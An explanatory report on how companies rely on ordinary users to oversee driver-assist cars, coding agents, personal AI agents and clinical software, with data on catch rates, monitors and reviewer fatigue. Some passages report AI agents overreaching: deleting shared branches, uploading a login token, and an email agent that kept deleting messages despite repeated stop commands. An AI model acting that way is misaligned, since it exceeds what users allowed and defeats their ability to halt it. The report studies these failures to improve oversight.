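# Selecting and preparing ordinary users to oversee AI agents

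## How products make the user responsible for catching errors

In user oversight, a company relies on the people who use its AI product to notice and stop the product's errors, meaning actions or outputs that do harm or defeat the task unless someone steps in. Companies that sell driver-assist systems rely on the driver to watch while the car steers, brakes and accelerates. Many makers of agents (AI systems that answer questions and also take actions, such as running commands, sending messages and buying things) rely on their users in the same way. In medicine, decision-support software advises a clinician, who then makes the decision. These users need a driving licence, a subscription or a medical degree, but no qualification in supervising machines.

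### A driver, a developer and a physician

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can steer through lane changes, motorway exits, roundabouts and turns at junctions, but the driver must watch the road throughout and take over when the car is about to go wrong. In its *Article 39* filing, Tesla asks European regulators to exempt the system from parts of the UN rules on driver assistance, and leaves the driver with "full responsibility for supervising the driving environment". Tesla still decides how the car drives. It asks the regulators to let the car start manoeuvres by itself, exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to match the traffic, and start a manoeuvre even while it is warning the driver about inattention. Tesla also decides how to monitor the driver. Its system gives escalating warnings and, if she does not respond, slows the car to a stop. She can choose among five driving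 styles, from "sloth" to "Mad Max", according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), but her responsibility is the same under each.

By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows the developer a permission prompt, a request for approval, before it runs a command or modifies a file. The developer reads the prompt and accepts or refuses. Anthropic keeps the list of actions that need no prompt, such as reading and searching files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal incident log of overreach that the developer has to catch, meaning actions beyond what the user asked for. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches (separate lines of work on a code project). Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure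 a live database.

A physician who uses decision support software enters a patient's findings and receives a suggested diagnosis. She has to weigh it against the history, the examination and the tests, and reject it if it is wrong. The vendor chooses the training data and the threshold above which a suggestion appears. In the United States, her ability to check the advice helps the vendor avoid a medical device review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that the software lets clinicians independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on it.

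### Level 2 as a division of responsibility

Driving has the most exact written division of work between the user and the automated system. Standard J3016, from the engineering standards body SAE International, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system controls steering and speed for sustained periods, and the driver completes what the standard calls object and event detection and response. This means she notices the cyclist or the closed lane and makes sure the car reacts. At Level 4, the vehicle needs no human driver within its operating area. Waymo's robotaxis are the usual example.

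The levels indicate who must supervise the car, though people easily read them as grades for skill, with a Level 2 car as a weak version of a Level 4 car. Tesla argues against this reading in its filing, quoting the standard's statement that the level "expresses the design intention for the feature". A car that can cross a complicated city by itself stays at Level 2 for as long as its maker intends the driver to supervise. A buyer therefore can't tell from the level how often the car errs.

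Tesla has an interest in this reading, since it wants regulators to accept a very capable system under a label that leaves responsibility with the driver. Still, it reads the standard correctly, so the driver's duty does not shrink as the software improves until the company changes its stated intention. Tesla also writes that the system's safety does not depend on flawless performance, because driver monitoring, driver education and the driver's ability to take over all contribute. The collision rates in the filing are therefore results for a car and a supervising driver together.

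AI agents and decision-support tools have no commonly used equivalent of J3016, the driving automation standard that defines the roles of the driver and the system. Buyers have to use default settings, help pages and terms of service to work out what the user is responsible for and what the product is responsible for.

### Terms for measuring oversight

Six terms recur in any discussion of how well users do this work. The examples here are invented.

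| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catch rate | The share of errors that the overseer stops in time | An agent attempts ten harmful deletions and the user refuses eight: 80% |
| False-alarm rate | The share of correct actions that the overseer wrongly stops | A driver cancels two of 100 safe lane changes: 2% |
| Silent error | An error that gives no outward sign | New billing code passes all its tests and charges the wrong tax |
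| Automation bias | The tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence speaks against it | A physician accepts a suggested diagnosis that the blood test on her desk contradicts |
| Vigilance decrement | The fall in detection as someone keeps watching for rare events | A driver corrects a drifting car in the first ten minutes and misses the same drift in the second hour |
| Approval fatigue | The habit of approving prompts unread after many harmless ones | A developer accepts the fiftieth prompt of the day, which deletes a folder |

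The first two only mean something as a pair. A user who refuses every prompt has a catch rate of 100% and gets no work done. Anthropic published both numbers for an automated check, a separate model that reviews an agent's actions and blocks dangerous ones in place of the user. Its first stage, a fast filter, caught about 93% of real overreaching actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first has flagged, cut the false alarms to 0.4%, and the catch rate fell to 83%. (The false-alarm figures come from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. The catch rates come from only 52 dangerous ones, so the 83% could be off by about ten points either way.)

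The same article does not report a catch rate or false-alarm rate for the human approvers. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. They may be approving prompts without checking them, but the acceptance rate alone is not enough to establish that. Suppose that 1,000 prompts include ten dangerous actions, and that the user refuses 70. If the ten are among the 70, the catch rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is about 6%. If none of them is, the catch rate is zero and the false-alarm rate is about 7%. The acceptance rate is 93% in both cases. To tell them apart, someone has to know which actions were errors, and one way to know is to plant harmless errors among the prompts.

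### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the central difficulty of user oversight in 1983, before any of these products existed, in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about the operators of industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they consider the human operator slow and unreliable, then leave the operator the parts they could not work out how to automate, which are mostly the hard ones. The operator must also check that the automatic controller is working properly, even though it was installed because it does the job better.

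Manual skill fades without use, so someone who has only watched for months is out of practice when the controller fails, and handling the failure is likely to take more than ordinary skill. Attention fades too. Bainbridge cited laboratory work on vigilance as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Contrary to how training is usually budgeted, the paper concludes that the most successful automated systems, where the operator rarely has to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

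Both mechanisms also affect paying users. TechSpot describes an Uber driver, Rohullah Hashimi, who estimates that he relies on Tesla's system about 95% of the time, which leaves 5% of his driving as practice for taking over. A developer who oversees a coding agent loses motivation more than practice. If the agent errs in one action out of 20 and shows 50 prompts a day, careful reading catches an error two or three times a day. If it errs in one action out of 5,000, careful reading catches an error about once in 100 working days. A permission prompt alerts the user at the moment of the action, so the user does not have to watch continuously, but approval fatigue then replaces the vigilance decrement as the main worry.

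A better system can be safer even if its user becomes less vigilant, because the harm that gets through depends on both the number of errors and the share that the user misses. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 actions and its user catches 90% of them, so ten get through. If the maker cuts the errors to ten and the user stops checking altogether, ten still get through. If the user catches even one of those ten, the improved system does less harm, provided that the errors are equally serious. But Bainbridge's argument counts against the claim that a company can improve its system and still rely on the catch rate it measured when errors were common.

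### Why companies rely on users anyway

Giving the user the job of catching errors makes sense because she is there when they happen. A driver can reach the brake in about a second, and no remote employee watching by video is better placed to intervene.

The user also knows what she wanted, while an automated check often has to infer this. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its check correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had authorised the action. In one case, a user told the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of changes to shared code), and the check accepted this as consent to a force-push, a command that overwrites the project's history. The user would have known whether she meant that. Anthropic therefore says that the check does not replace careful human review when the stakes are high, and that it is arguably a step back for someone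 who already reads every prompt carefully. The company built the check because many users had stopped doing so.

Drivers and developers also have a reason to pay attention that a hired reviewer lacks, because the driver is inside the car and the developer's own files are at risk. But errors can also harm people other than the overseer. An inattentive driver endangers pedestrians who never agreed to the risk, a developer may share a database with colleagues, and a wrong diagnosis harms the patient rather than the person overseeing the system.

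Finally, user oversight costs the company almost nothing. The company would have to pay an employee to review each action, and an employee reviewing a personal agent's actions would also have to read the customer's email. Relying on users makes it possible to sell some products that would otherwise be too expensive. Companies can also add more prompts without paying for the user attention they take up.

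### Consumer agents

Until the autumn of 2026, the agents that relied on user oversight were mostly tools for programmers. In September, OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents inside ChatGPT, only for subscribers to its $100-a-month Pro plan. It opened them to the $20 Plus plan on 2 December (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). A dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, without a new instruction each time.

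OpenAI asks these users for several kinds of oversight. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* tells them to choose what the dot may do on its own, review its work and correct its course, and adds that they can pause it at any time. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, found that a new dot starts with its own virtual computer and little else, then asks permission to use more tools as tasks require them. Some actions also need the user's approval. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought has become $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature need approval too, and a new activity view lets users monitor, stop or redirect background tasks, according to Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*. OpenAI's *How we build safety,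 security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a separate check before dots act among the company's own safeguards.

How much checking falls to the user depends on the product and its settings. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings for connected apps that range from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", with a middle setting under which ChatGPT approves low-risk actions automatically. Users should review the app, the account and the proposed action before approving, though OpenAI may deny some sensitive actions without asking them. Under the middle setting, users therefore review only actions that ChatGPT has not already approved or blocked. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes a stricter default for a competing agent, Work, which stops for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. Sometimes another person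 decides what needs approval. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* explains that agents built by companies for their staff need human approval by default for actions that change data, but that the agent's author can change this.

An always-on agent weakens two of the arguments for user oversight. The user is often absent, because the dot keeps working between conversations, and reviewing its work afterwards takes effort. Voorhees had to scroll back through one long thread that the search function did not cover. The user's aim is also less definite. Overreach is easy to define when the user has asked for something, but much harder when the agent looks for ways to help before anyone asks. The permissions the user set in advance then have to take the place of a request.

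The requirements for access don't concern her ability to do any of this. A Plus subscriber must be at least 18 and live in a supported region. Pro subscribers got access before the general release, and Forlini reports that OpenAI worked with them to make Dots more reliable. But they had qualified by paying for the more expensive plan, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz that the company started with them because of the computing power Dots use and to learn how people use Dots.

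OpenAI vets customers for some models and uses to prevent misuse. Academic labs need "trusted-access approval" to use its life-science model, GPT-Rosalind, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, and OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* limits certain security work to approved organisations and their approved members. The company wants to know whether an applicant might do harm with a powerful model. Screening for oversight, which means admitting or refusing users by their measured behaviour or skill, would have to establish whether a well-meaning applicant notices when the model is about to do harm by itself, which even a biologist with a spotless record could fail to do.

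## Working out what the user must catch, and how fast

Before a company selects or trains anyone to oversee a product, it has to know which errors the product makes and what a person would have to do about each. It can list the errors from its incident log, complaints and pre-release tests. For each error, it then asks whether the user can see it, would recognise it as wrong and could stop it in time. The answers vary a lot, even within one product. The judgements in this table are illustrative.

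| Error | Can the user see it? | Would she recognise it? | Could she stop it in time? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A car drifts slowly towards the lane marking | Yes, if she is watching | Yes | Usually |
| A car sets off from a standstill at a red light | Yes, if she is watching | Yes | Perhaps, within a second or two |
| An agent asks permission to delete a shared branch | Yes, in the prompt | Only if she knows who else uses the branch | Yes, because the agent waits |
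| An agent writes billing code that passes its tests and charges the wrong tax | Only by reading the code | Only if she knows the tax rule | Yes, until the code goes live |
| Decision support fails to flag a dangerous drug combination | No, because nothing appears on the screen | Only if she already knows the danger | Yes, until the patient takes the drugs |

Complaints alone are a poor basis for the list because they leave out errors that customers didn't notice.

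### The catch rate as a chain

A user catches an error only if she gets through every step, so the probabilities multiply:

catch rate = P(notice) × P(recognise, given notice) × P(act in time, given recognition)

Suppose that drivers notice 80% of a car's errors, recognise 70% of the ones they notice, and act in time on half of the ones they recognise. The catch rate is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28. Of every 100 errors, 72 get through, although none of the three figures looks disastrous by itself. (These numbers are invented. Measured catch rates for drivers, agent users and clinicians come in the next three sections.)

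Selection can help mostly with noticing and recognition. A company can choose drivers who keep their eyes on the road, or developers who already know what a force-push does. Training mostly improves recognition by teaching people which errors the product tends to make, and practice can speed up their response a little. Interface design can help with every step, and it is nearly the only way to give users much more time, through earlier alerts, a pause before the action or a way to undo it.

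In the example, if selection raises noticing to 0.9 and training raises recognition to 0.85, the catch rate rises from 28% to 38%. If the company instead redesigns the product so that users act in time on 90% of the errors they recognise, the original, untrained users catch 50%. Without the redesign, even users who noticed and recognised every error would catch only 50%.

A company has to work out these figures separately for each kind of error. A user with an overall catch rate of 36% might catch about a third of every kind, or might catch 72% of the slow errors and none of the fast ones, if both are equally common. Improving one step can also make another worse. A chime one second before a crash makes almost every driver notice the danger but leaves almost all of them too little time to act, so the catch rate hardly changes.

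A permission prompt removes the time pressure, since the agent waits for an answer. The catch rate then depends on whether users read the prompt and recognise the error, which they may miss when overreach looks like help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a professional software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The prompts described each action in plain language. At one point the assistant requested permission to read the user's recent bank transactions to help with the trip budget, and at another to call the airport to confirm the flight. Many participants approved these actions, though the user had asked for neither.

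Errors are harder still to recognize when careful people would disagree about what counts as one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label 125 actions of a coding agent. The "cautious" reviewer called 45 of them safe and the "pragmatic" one 87. Because the reviewers were simulated, the gap is weak evidence of how much people disagree. But until a company decides whether, say, installing an extra software package counts as overreach, it cannot measure how often users catch it.

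### How much time drivers get

In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into Teslas that broke traffic laws while Full Self-Driving was engaged. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents for the inquiry (PE25012). Fourteen were crashes, and 23 people were injured. In most of the reports, the car ran a red light or entered a lane of oncoming traffic.

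Some of the cars that ran red lights had first come to a complete stop. A driver who has just watched the car stop has reason to think it identified the signal correctly, and has very little time to brake when it moves off again. Some lane changes reportedly came with "little notice to a driver or opportunity to intervene". NHTSA accepts that the driver of a Level 2 car remains fully responsible, but it wants to know whether some manoeuvres are so unexpected that they "forestall the driver's supervision", and whether the driver had a warning or enough time to respond.

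In December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla to assess for each crash whether an attentive driver could have adequately intervened (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). It also asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, with the car's planned path, its alerts, its reading of the driver's attention, and the driver's steering and braking. This timeline would help distinguish a driver who was not watching from one who was watching but had no time to intervene. NHTSA later gave Tesla longer to supply some of the answers (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026).

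Nobody can calculate a catch rate from the incident reports. In some of the 44 incidents without a crash, the driver may have stepped in, and in others there may have been nothing to hit. Drivers who correct the car without trouble also have little reason to report it to the regulator.

A second NHTSA inquiry concerns cars that fail to react in poor visibility. Full Self-Driving relies on cameras, which glare, fog and dust can impair, and Tesla's software is supposed to detect this and warn the driver. NHTSA opened the inquiry as PE24031 in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, in March 2026, after identifying nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system in the crashes it reviewed either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately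 before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which the alert was missing or came too late for the driver to react. In these crashes, the system also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed.

A car that fails to brake gives its driver less to notice than one that swerves, because at first nothing happens. A car travelling at 100 km/h, or about 28 metres a second, towards a stationary lorry must begin braking about 129 metres away to stop gently, at 3 m/s². Hard braking, at 7 m/s², takes about 55 metres. Between those two points the driver has 74 metres, or about 2.6 seconds, to conclude that the car is not going to brake and to do it herself. Reaching the pedal takes about one of those seconds, which leaves her roughly a second and a half to decide. She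 could routinely brake as soon as the car seems late, but her false alarms would then interrupt many correct stops. An alert ten seconds earlier, when the cameras first lose their view, would give her far more time.

NHTSA was still gathering evidence in July 2026. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in. The agency asked how long the system takes to detect poor visibility, how soon it then alerts the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. It also asked for Tesla's data on driver reaction times and the criteria used to recruit the people tested, because practised test drivers may react faster than customers do.

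Other questions in the letter are relevant to noticing and recognition. NHTSA asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers. It also asked whether public statements, including Tesla's post that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions", imply more capability than the car has. A driver who believes that post has less reason to take over in fog.

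### An agent that ignored its user

A driver who reacts in time can rely on the brake. Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, had no such control in February 2026, when she gave OpenClaw, an agent running on her home computer, access to her email inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting, but it began deleting her email.

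Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's own account and describes her screenshots. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. By 6:03 she had sent three messages telling it to stop, the last in capitals, but it was still issuing delete commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Yue had noticed and recognised the error, and few users could know more about how agents go wrong, but this did not save the emails deleted while she was typing.

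Her original instruction had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses the earlier part of a conversation to stay within its memory limit, and the instruction was lost. Yue called this a "rookie mistake", according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026). The mistake is easy to make because a small trial cannot reveal a fault that appears only at full size. A company that relies on users to stop its agent should therefore test the stop control under a realistic load, and from the device the user will be holding.

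Yan concludes that software does not necessarily enforce an instruction given in ordinary language. If the agent's account had allowed it to read email but not delete it, losing the instruction would have done no harm. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or an undo option afterwards.

OpenClaw's developers made a narrower fix. Release 2026.2.24 added more phrases that halt the agent, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", both of which Yue had typed (OpenClaw, 2026). The phrase still has to stand alone, so the agent may carry on if the user adds an explanation. A stop button outside the conversation would not depend on the user's wording.

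### Attention as a budget

Asking the user before every action would have protected Yue's inbox if the software had enforced it. But each prompt also uses up some of her attention, and Turan models what happens when it runs out. In the model, fixed rules and a language model score the 125 coding-agent actions for risk. The system sends every action above a chosen score to a reviewer and runs the rest. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C reviews and then tires. At review number ℓ, the probability of catching a dangerous action is

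r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan varied the score above which the system asks for review and found that asking about everything was never the safest setting.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when sending all |
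| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This is a simulation, not a study of people. Turan assumed that the reviewer tires in this way, and says that the result follows from the assumption. Real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh, and they can recover during a break, which the formula leaves out. About two thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous because Turan chose hard cases, so a company should not copy the 64% or the 72% into its product.

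The result also holds only if the filter does better than chance at choosing which actions can run without review. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous and evenly spread, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25. By Turan's formula, she catches between five and six of the ten if she reviews everything. If a good filter lets 60 actions run without review, only one of them dangerous, she reviews the other 40 and catches between eight and nine. If the filter picks its 60 at random, six dangerous actions run without review, and she catches fewer than four of the ten.

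Prompts for harmless or easily reversed actions are the obvious ones to drop. Prompts that the user can't judge also waste her attention. A person who has never programmed learns little from a request to approve a line of shell code, and will probably approve it. But the company can't remove that prompt and let the command run without some other protection.

### Errors to take out of the user's hands

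However carefully a company selects users, it must use other means to prevent errors that no attentive user could catch. To find these errors, it can test whether its best people, rested and trained, stop each one in time. They should not know when the error is coming, since customers won't. If they almost never stop it, customers won't either, and stricter screening will not solve the problem.

The fix depends on which step fails. If users have too little time to respond, the company can delay the action, make it reversible, or keep a driver-assist system from engaging in conditions where its alerts come too late. If users cannot see or recognise the error, the company can withhold the permission the agent would need, or use an automated check to block the action. If nothing prevents the error reliably enough, given the harm it could do, the company should leave the feature out.

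## How well drivers catch the errors of driver-assist systems

Nobody has published a catch rate for ordinary customers who supervise a driver-assist system on public roads. Calculating one would require counting every error the car made, including those that drivers corrected without thinking. Researchers have measured catch rates in experiments by staging an error and counting the drivers who dealt with it. The rates range from zero to about 86%, depending heavily on the error.

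### Staged errors

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reported three test-track experiments with 106 drivers of a Volvo that seemed to drive itself very reliably. In two of the experiments, 76 drivers met an obstacle that the car did not avoid, and 21 of those drivers (28%) hit it while looking at it. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the video of those 76 drives to find out what had gone wrong.

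Researchers told 76 drivers to supervise a Volvo throughout the drive and step in when needed, and said that its driver-assist system could not handle objects in the lane. Sixty of the drivers heard this in classroom training. Each driver then supervised the car for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h, with a safety driver in the back. The vehicle ahead then swerved out of the lane, revealing a garbage bag or an inflatable car about 60 metres, or three seconds, away. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning. Of the drivers, 72% caught the error, give or take ten points for a sample of this size.

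Drivers have to notice, recognise and act in time, and they almost never failed at noticing. All but one kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. But 95% of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, and 77% said they had realised too late, or never, that they had to act themselves. About a third of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

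Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not reduce crashes. Nine of the 30 drivers under that rule crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without it. Pipkorn and colleagues think the rule might still help with other errors, such as an abrupt swerve. Crashing was much more closely linked to trust. All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle, and none of the 26 who reported low trust crashed. But the researchers asked about trust after the event, so drivers who had just hit the garbage bag may have said they trusted the car to explain what they did.

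Some drivers deliberately delay stepping in. *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021), a study for NHTSA, tested 96 people in a modified Infiniti on a closed road in Virginia. For some, the car drifted over the lane marking; for others, the vehicle ahead swerved away to reveal a slow one. The car gave no alert in either case. Thirteen drivers had still not reacted after six seconds, when the experimenter stepped in. At most 86% therefore caught the error, and the true figure may be lower because the cruise control could slow the car for the vehicle ahead without the driver's help. Several people who were watching the road did not brake because, they said, they wanted to "see what the car would do". Waiting is reasonable when the car usually copes, but a driver approaching a stationary lorry on a motorway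 can wait only a second or two.

Before the drive, Russell and colleagues had led some participants to expect a more capable system than others did. People with high expectations had about three times the odds of having their hands off the wheel just before the surprise, but they did not respond measurably later. After the surprise, drivers in every group kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more, but their stated trust in the system did not change significantly.

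Both of these experiments used errors that most drivers could handle. The 2023 simulator study *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* used harder ones. In its first scenario, the system reached its steering limit in a curve, and all 32 drivers entered the oncoming lane. They first had to return their hands to the wheel, and their steering reactions took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds. In the second scenario, the car braked for no reason, which is known as phantom braking. Drivers can override it by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of the 32 failed to do so, although half the group had received the kind of explanation found in a car's manual.

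| Staged error | Drivers | Stopped in time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A slow vehicle appears, or the car leaves its lane (Russell and colleagues) | 96 | 86% at most |
| A stationary obstacle appears three seconds ahead (Pipkorn and colleagues) | 76 | 72% |
| The car brakes for no reason (*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*) | 32 | 22% |
| Steering reaches its limit in a curve (same study) | 32 | 0% |

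These results all predate 2025, and none comes from a system that handles city streets as Full Self-Driving does. It is hard to say which way that biases them. The participants knew they were in a study, which probably made them more alert than customers are. They had also used the system for a few hours at most, while a customer who has gone 10,000 miles without a serious error has had far longer to come to trust the car.

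The obstacle test at least resembles real crashes. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, a 2025 study, describes one from December 2022, in which a car with driver assistance switched on hit an engineering vehicle in a construction zone. The road was a straight, lit urban expressway, and the weather was clear. The car gave no warning, and it braked and steered only when it was already close to the other vehicle. The study attributes the crash partly to the driver's over-reliance on the system.

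### Attention over weeks of use

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, has followed drivers for longer, in ordinary traffic. Its first such study, with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tracked 20 volunteers for a month. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, they took both hands off the wheel and fiddled with electronics more often as they came to trust the system. (IIHS has since revised the underlying paper.)

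Two more month-long studies followed in 2024. In one, 29 volunteers drove with Volvo's Pilot Assist in three groups, each with different software (Malay Mail, 2024). IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that one group was distracted for more than 30% of the time it used the system, in both the first two weeks and the last two. The researchers could not tell whether the software explained the differences between the groups, but using the system was associated with more distraction in all three.

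In the other study, 14 people drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3. None had used Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assist system, or anything like it before. When the car reminded them to pay attention, they responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel, and this mostly kept the warnings from escalating. If a system trains people to think that attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, "then that's exactly what they'll do", David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said, as quoted by Malay Mail. The sample is too small to put much weight on the averages, but the study suggests that a driver can learn to satisfy a reminder without looking up for long.

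More recent work agrees about where drivers look. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (2025) summarises evidence that when drivers use Level 2 systems with their hands off the wheel, their gaze wanders more widely and they look less at the centre of the road and at places where danger is likely. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) suggests this happens because people who steer use their eyes to guide their hands, and automatic steering breaks that connection. It cites an earlier experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers with automatic steering looked further ahead than manual drivers, then drove less steadily when they had to take over around an obstacle.

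A driver who looks away 30% of the time does not miss 30% of errors, because the effect of looking away depends on how quickly the error develops. If the car drifts slowly towards the lane marking, she will probably look back before it gets there. If it sets off through a red light, a two-second glance at her phone may take up all the time she had to react. The drivers who hit the garbage bag were looking at it, so gaze data can identify drivers who will miss fast errors, but not those who see an error and wait for the car to deal with it.

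### Autopilot crashes in which the driver had time

NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot is the largest official review of what happens when supervision fails. Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with automatic steering within the lane. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes from early 2018 to August 2023 in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, an object or a person in its path. Thirteen of these 211 crashes killed a total of 14 people.

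For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators had enough data to work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109, the driver had at least five seconds. At 100 km/h, a driver can reach the brake in that time with 111 metres left, about twice the distance needed for a hard stop. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents for which NHTSA could establish the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before the impact or not at all. One of the cases is a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, where a Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a lorry turning across its path. The agency concluded that an attentive driver would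 have seen the lorry in time to avoid it.

These figures reveal a lot about why supervision fails, but they don't measure how often it fails. Suppose Autopilot overlooks 1,000 obstacles and drivers brake for 990 of them. Investigators receive only the other ten cases, and in nearly all of those the driver will have reacted late, even though drivers caught 99% of the errors. The 82% is a share of crashes, so it doesn't measure the share of errors that drivers miss.

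The drivers in these crashes had satisfied Tesla's attention monitoring as it then worked, which is why NHTSA put much of the blame on the design. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak driver monitoring with a system that people could use almost anywhere. It also objected to the name Autopilot, and to steering that resisted drivers' corrections and then switched off, whereas competing systems accepted a correction and resumed. In December 2023 Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot, conceding that its controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", as quoted in NHTSA's follow-up inquiry into the recall. In its summary closing the original investigation, NHTSA counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a role, and described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

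Even a driver who does act can make things worse, and a catch rate that counts every intervention as a success would include such cases. In 55 of the crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, the driver seems to have accidentally switched off the automatic steering by moving the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on and the car kept its speed with nobody steering. Forty-three of these crashes came within five seconds of the override. In a more extreme case, which is under investigation, a Tesla with Full Self-Driving engaged left a residential street in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed a person inside a house. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and the car was doing more than 70 mph where the limit is 30. The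 board has not determined why.

### Tesla's collision rates

Tesla argues that cars using its current system crash less. The European filing compares Full Self-Driving with manual driving in Teslas that have active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. The rates below are for North America from January to October 2025 and count major collisions, in which an airbag or a similar restraint fired.

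| Type of road | Full Self-Driving, per million miles | Manual, per million miles | Difference | Collisions with Full Self-Driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% | 142 |
| Arterial | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% | 29 |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% | 162 |
| Local access | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% | 49 |

These differences are large, and chance does not explain them. The reductions in minor collisions are similar, at 48% to 59%. Tesla also reports that collision rates off the highway fell from 2024 to 2025 while drivers disengaged the system less often, though only the fall on urban collector roads was clearly statistically significant. On highways the rate rose slightly, which could easily be chance. The off-highway results are fair evidence against the worry that a better system makes its drivers careless and cancels its own benefit.

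But drivers choose when to switch the system on. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and describes the results as associations. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the collision rate on some type of road is 0.5 per million miles in easy conditions and 2 in hard ones, whether or not the system is on. If 30% of manual miles are hard, the manual rate is 0.95. If drivers use the system mostly in easy conditions, so that only 5% of its miles are hard, its rate is 0.575. That is 39% lower, about the reduction on local roads, even though the system makes no difference. The 69% reduction on arterial roads is harder to explain this way, because on the same assumptions, even drivers who never used the system in hard conditions would produce a reduction of only 47%.

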